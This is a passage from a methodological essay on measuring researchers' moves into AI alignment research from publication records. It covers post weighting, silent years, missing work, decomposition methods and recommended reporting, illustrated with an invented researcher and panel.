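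| 1 | 0% | 33% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If we define the move to alignment as the first year in which alignment makes up more than half of the researcher's work, the move happens in 2024 if we count only papers, and in 2022 if we count posts equally. If each post counts as a quarter of a paper, the move happens in 2023, because the four posts from 2022 equal that year's one reinforcement learning paper and alignment makes up exactly half of the work.

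The analyst can also calculate the weight at which the answer changes. With R reinforcement learning papers, A alignment papers and P alignment posts in a year, alignment has the majority if the weight w of a post satisfies

w > (R − A) / P

For 2022 this gives (1 − 0)/4 = 0.25, and for 2021 it gives (2 − 0)/1 = 2. Adeyemi's move therefore falls in 2022 for any weight above 0.25 and no greater than 2. Counting a post as half a paper or as a whole one gives the same year.

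No single weight is right for every post. The author mentioned earlier spent less than 20 hours on a post and another 89 turning it into a paper, which would give the post a weight of just under one fifth, but that is one case, and some posts take months. Weighting by length would favor wordy posts. It is more honest to try several weights and report which conclusions depend on the choice.

The definition of a move adds to the spread.

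| Rule for entry into alignment | Papers only | Posts at 1/4 | Posts at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| any alignment work in the year | 2024 | 2021 | 2021 |
| more than half of the year's work | 2024 | 2023 | 2022 |
| alignment work worth at least two papers | 2025 | 2024 | 2022 |

Adeyemi's entry can fall in any year from 2021 to 2025, with no mistake in the data about what she wrote or when.

Counting posts also changes how far she seems to have moved. Between 2020–2022 and 2023–2025, her papers went from all reinforcement learning to all alignment, a divergence of 1 bit. With posts counted equally, the divergence is only 0.35 bits, because five of her 11 works in the first period were already about alignment. The fuller record shows that she moved earlier and more gradually.

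### Years without papers

A year with no papers can mean the researcher did nothing, did something secret, wrote only forum posts, or published papers that the database has assigned to somebody else. Lu and colleagues skip such years and compare each active year with the previous active year. Adeyemi's papers are on reinforcement learning in 2022 and alignment in 2024, with none recorded for 2023, so this rule dates her move to 2024, although 2023 would fit the papers just as well.

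In Lu and colleagues' data, each additional year without papers was associated with about 6% higher odds of moving into AI. Researchers may stop publishing while they learn a new subject, or a longer gap may give them more time to change topic. Missing papers could also produce this pattern if work done during a change of topic is the most likely to go unpublished or be missing from databases. The regression can't separate these explanations.

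*Assessing the Reliability of Longitudinal Bibliometric Rankings under Incomplete Citation Histories* (Papa, 2026) addresses a similar problem in yearly citation counts. The data cover 595 publications on one researcher's Google Scholar profile, and many years have no count. A missing count might mean that there were no citations or that the retrieval failed. Papa therefore calculated each measure in three ways: using only recorded counts, filling gaps between recorded years with zeros, and filling every missing year with zeros. Growth rates could be computed for 196 publications with the first method, 257 with the second, and 490 with the third.

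Filling the gaps did not change the order of the publications that already had a score, but newly scored publications pushed others down the ranking. On a measure of citation acceleration, the strictest and loosest rules had only 36 of their top 50 publications in common. Two versions of a panel can therefore correlate perfectly even when their membership differs greatly, which is a good reason to report how many people each rule admits.

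An analyst can't fill gaps in a topic panel with zeros, because a researcher with no documents in a given year has no topic shares for that year. The analyst can instead calculate the result under two extreme assumptions. Suppose that in 2025 a panel of 100 researchers has 60 who work mostly on reinforcement learning, 20 who work mostly on alignment and 20 with no documents. If none of the missing 20 work mostly on alignment, alignment's share of the panel is 20%. If all of them do, it is 40%. Leaving them out gives 25%, which is correct only if a quarter of them work mostly on alignment.

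For an individual, the bounds apply to the date of the move. Adeyemi's papers put hers in either 2023 or 2024. Counting posts equally with papers gives 2022, which is outside that range because 2022 has one paper, on her old topic, and so isn't a silent year. Bounds for silent years allow for years with no documents, but not for missing work in years that have some.

### Newcomers

Lu and colleagues include first-time authors in their inflow figures but not in their count of 918,862 moves. Suppose 10 researchers switch from systems to AI in one year and 30 others publish their first computer science papers, all on AI. The inflow to AI is 40, but only 10 people have changed label.

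Some of the 30 may be experienced researchers from other fields. The labels come only from computer science papers, so a physicist with 50 physics papers who then writes a first paper on AI counts as a new entrant. Lu and colleagues calculate academic age from all of an author's papers in any discipline, so their data can be used to find these people. A panel for alignment should use academic age to separate students from career changers, because many of the people funders want to attract come from physics, economics or mathematics.

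Jurgens separated newcomers from established authors and looked at each newcomer's first three first-author papers. The share who published mostly at language conferences and journals fell from 84% among those who started in 2019 to 74% among those who started in 2024. The cohorts differ slightly, though, because newcomers from 2019 had about seven years to write the three required papers and those from 2024 had only about two, so the later cohort includes only people who published quickly.

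Jurgens's second group of newcomers consisted of people who had declared a PhD. Most of their starting dates came from OpenReview, which gives better dates but served mainly general machine learning conferences until 2021. The group therefore underrepresents students who at first published only at language conferences.

### Why the missing work is not a random sample

The fraction of a researcher's work missing from the records depends on employer, subfield, seniority and year, all of which can change when someone moves into alignment. Missing work can therefore bias topic shares. If the same fraction of every kind of work were missing for every researcher, topic shares would be noisier but still about right on average.

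Employers differ greatly in how much their researchers publish. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a Chinese-language news report by 许 (2026), describes a study by John Ioannidis and colleagues of 317 AI start-ups valued at over $1 billion. The team counted papers and preprints with a company researcher as first or corresponding author, and more than half of the companies had none. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees, but only eight had five or more such papers, so a panel requiring five would include almost nobody from the company. The study did not count blog posts or technical reports, which many AI companies prefer. Most of the 4,500 employees aren't researchers, and many researchers are listed as middle authors, so the figures don't measure how many people do unpublished research.

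Posts can't fill all of this gap, because employers also restrict informal writing. Wilkins (2026) reports frustration among Google DeepMind staff in London with legally binding limits on what they may say, in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. Restrictions can also affect people outside the companies. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they worry about trade secrets. An independent researcher who tests their models may therefore have a gap in the record that depends on which company was the client.

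The amount of missing work also varies by subfield. Silva used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and found that AI safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Over the same period, agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems, fell from 17.6% of the safety papers to 0.6%. That works out to about six agent foundations papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025, so the subject stayed tiny at these conferences while the rest of safety research grew. Since theoretical alignment work has tended to appear on forums, a panel built from these conferences would miss almost everyone who moved into agent foundations, but far fewer of those who moved into experimental work.

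Seniority probably matters too, though there is less evidence for this. Professors often appear as last author on their students' papers, so they can have a full publication record in years when they write little themselves. Forum posts usually list only the people who wrote them. A newcomer without a university post may have ten forum posts and no papers, and will be missing from a publication database.

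The loss also changes from year to year. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry funded less than 2% of AI papers in 2015 and more than 11% in 2020, and that this share has since fallen by 14%, to roughly 9.5%. This may be because large companies now publish more through their own channels, but the share would also fall if the number of academic papers grew faster than the number funded by industry. Preprint rules, such as arXiv's limit on monthly submissions and its earlier restriction on review articles, also affect the record in particular years. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) classified 59.7% of the computer science preprints that OpenAlex labels "Safety Research", a category that isn't limited to AI, as reviews, so the restriction on reviews will have affected that subject more than most.

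### When new habits look like new research

Suppose a group of researchers spends 40% of its work on alignment in one period and 50% in the next, with the rest on reinforcement learning. In both periods, 90% of the reinforcement learning work appears as papers. For alignment, the share that appears as papers rises from 20% to 50% as people start sending work to conferences instead of forums. In a panel that includes only papers, alignment's share of the work rises from 13% to 36%, an increase of 23 percentage points when the true increase is 10.

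Jurgens separated changes of topic from changes of venue with a method from labour economics, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. It also works for papers and posts. Let wₖ be the share of all work on topic k, and sₖ the share of that work that appears as papers. The change in the overall share of papers is

Σ (change in wₖ) × (average sₖ) + Σ (average wₖ) × (change in sₖ)

The averages are over the two periods. Papers made up 62% of the group's work in the first period and 70% in the second, a rise of 8 points. The first sum is −0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.35 = −0.055, because the group moved towards the topic where papers are a smaller share of the work. The second is 0.45 × 0.3 = +0.135, because alignment researchers published more of their work as papers. Without that change, the share of papers would have fallen.

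In Jurgens's data, with topics defined as OpenAlex subfields, changes in habit explained 58% of the gain at general machine learning venues, and changes in topic explained the rest. To apply the same analysis to papers and posts, the analyst has to collect the posts first, because a database of papers alone can't show that the same work used to appear somewhere else.

Missing data can also look like a change in researchers' habits. Li and colleagues found that the share of machine learning papers with an industry author fell to 11.4% in 2020–2024, while the share of author pairs from different countries fell to 5.0%. They suggest that companies turned to in-house research and that relations between China and the United States worsened. But both measures depend on the affiliations in OpenAlex, which are often missing for recent papers. Missing affiliations could lower both figures even if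 researchers kept working with the same people.

### False exit, late entry and selection

An analyst who looked only at Adeyemi's papers at the end of 2023 would have seen yearly counts of three, two, one and none. Adeyemi would have seemed to be leaving research, even though she wrote more posts about alignment that year than in any other. A 2025 update would then have made her appear to return after a break.

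False exits may be getting more common. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) summarises a study of 143,000 AI researchers by Jurowetzki and colleagues, who found that moves from universities to industry were increasing. The study could only follow researchers who kept publishing something, so anyone who joined a company and stopped publishing would disappear from its data. Unless a CV or website shows that someone left research, it is safer to label them "no public record" than to count an exit. The last two or three years of a panel need particular care, because papers from those years may not have appeared yet.

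Late entry is harder to notice because the panel does contain the move, but in the wrong year. *The demography of the peripatetic researcher*, a study of scientists who move between countries, warns that publication delays hide the exact date of a move. In alignment research, the delay also depends on the person. A researcher who goes straight to conference papers may appear a year late, while Adeyemi appears two years late because she posted on a forum first.

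Leaving out forum posts can reverse a conclusion about cause. If a grant programme had opened in early 2023, Adeyemi's papers would suggest that she entered alignment afterwards, and the funder might count her as a success. But her posts show that alignment was already most of her work in 2022. If many people post before they publish, an analyst who uses only papers will credit such programmes with moves that had already happened.

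Selecting researchers by how much they publish affects what a typical move looks like in the data. Suppose 50 reinforcement learning researchers move into alignment at universities and another 50 at companies. If 45 of the first group and 15 of the second publish enough papers to qualify for the panel, 75% of the movers in the data will work at universities, compared with 50% of all movers.

The company researchers who do qualify may also be unusual. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with an industry author declined at five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024, while those papers became better documented. One explanation it offers is that the remaining industry papers are essentially academic research by people with academic backgrounds. If so, these researchers are a poor guide to colleagues who no longer publish. Giving forum posts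 more weight helps with colleagues who post, but not with those who publish neither papers nor posts.

### What to report

A panel of people entering alignment should come with at least four things:

1. the main result with posts and without them
2. the result at several weights, such as 1/4, 1/2 and 1, with the weight at which the conclusion changes
3. upper and lower bounds that allow for silent years, with the number of people each rule admits
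4. a hand-checked sample that includes movers, non-movers and silent people

The list of people should also depend only on what they did in the first period. Any condition on later work, such as requiring another paper on the old topic, can remove the people the study is trying to find.

In an invented panel of 400 reinforcement learning researchers, 32 count as having moved into alignment by 2025 if only papers are included. The number rises to 49 if a post counts for a quarter as much as a paper, 55 if it counts for half as much, and 58 if it counts equally. Another 36 people have neither papers nor posts in the final period. With posts counted equally, the share who moved is therefore between 14.5% (58 of 400), if none of those 36 moved, and 23.5% (94 of 400), if all of them did.

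The analyst then checks 20 people from each group against CVs, personal websites and, where possible, the researchers' own accounts. The check confirms 18 of the 20 apparent movers. It also finds one mover among the 20 apparent non-movers and five among the 20 silent people. Scaling up each group gives

58 × 0.90 + 306 × 0.05 + 36 × 0.25 = 76.5

or about 19% of the panel. The single mover found among the non-movers adds 15 people to the estimate, because that group is so large. With only 20 people checked, the true number of hidden movers in it could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to about 76. Most of any extra checking time should therefore go to people who seem not to have moved.

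Each study needs its own check of author attributions, because error rates can differ widely between studies. Lu and colleagues found correct attributions for 96 of 100 OpenAlex authors. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* found nine errors in a check of 20, mostly merged profiles of people with ambiguous names, and moved its results about authors to an appendix with strong warnings. Even with such small samples, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The two checks may have covered different kinds of authors or counted different things as errors.
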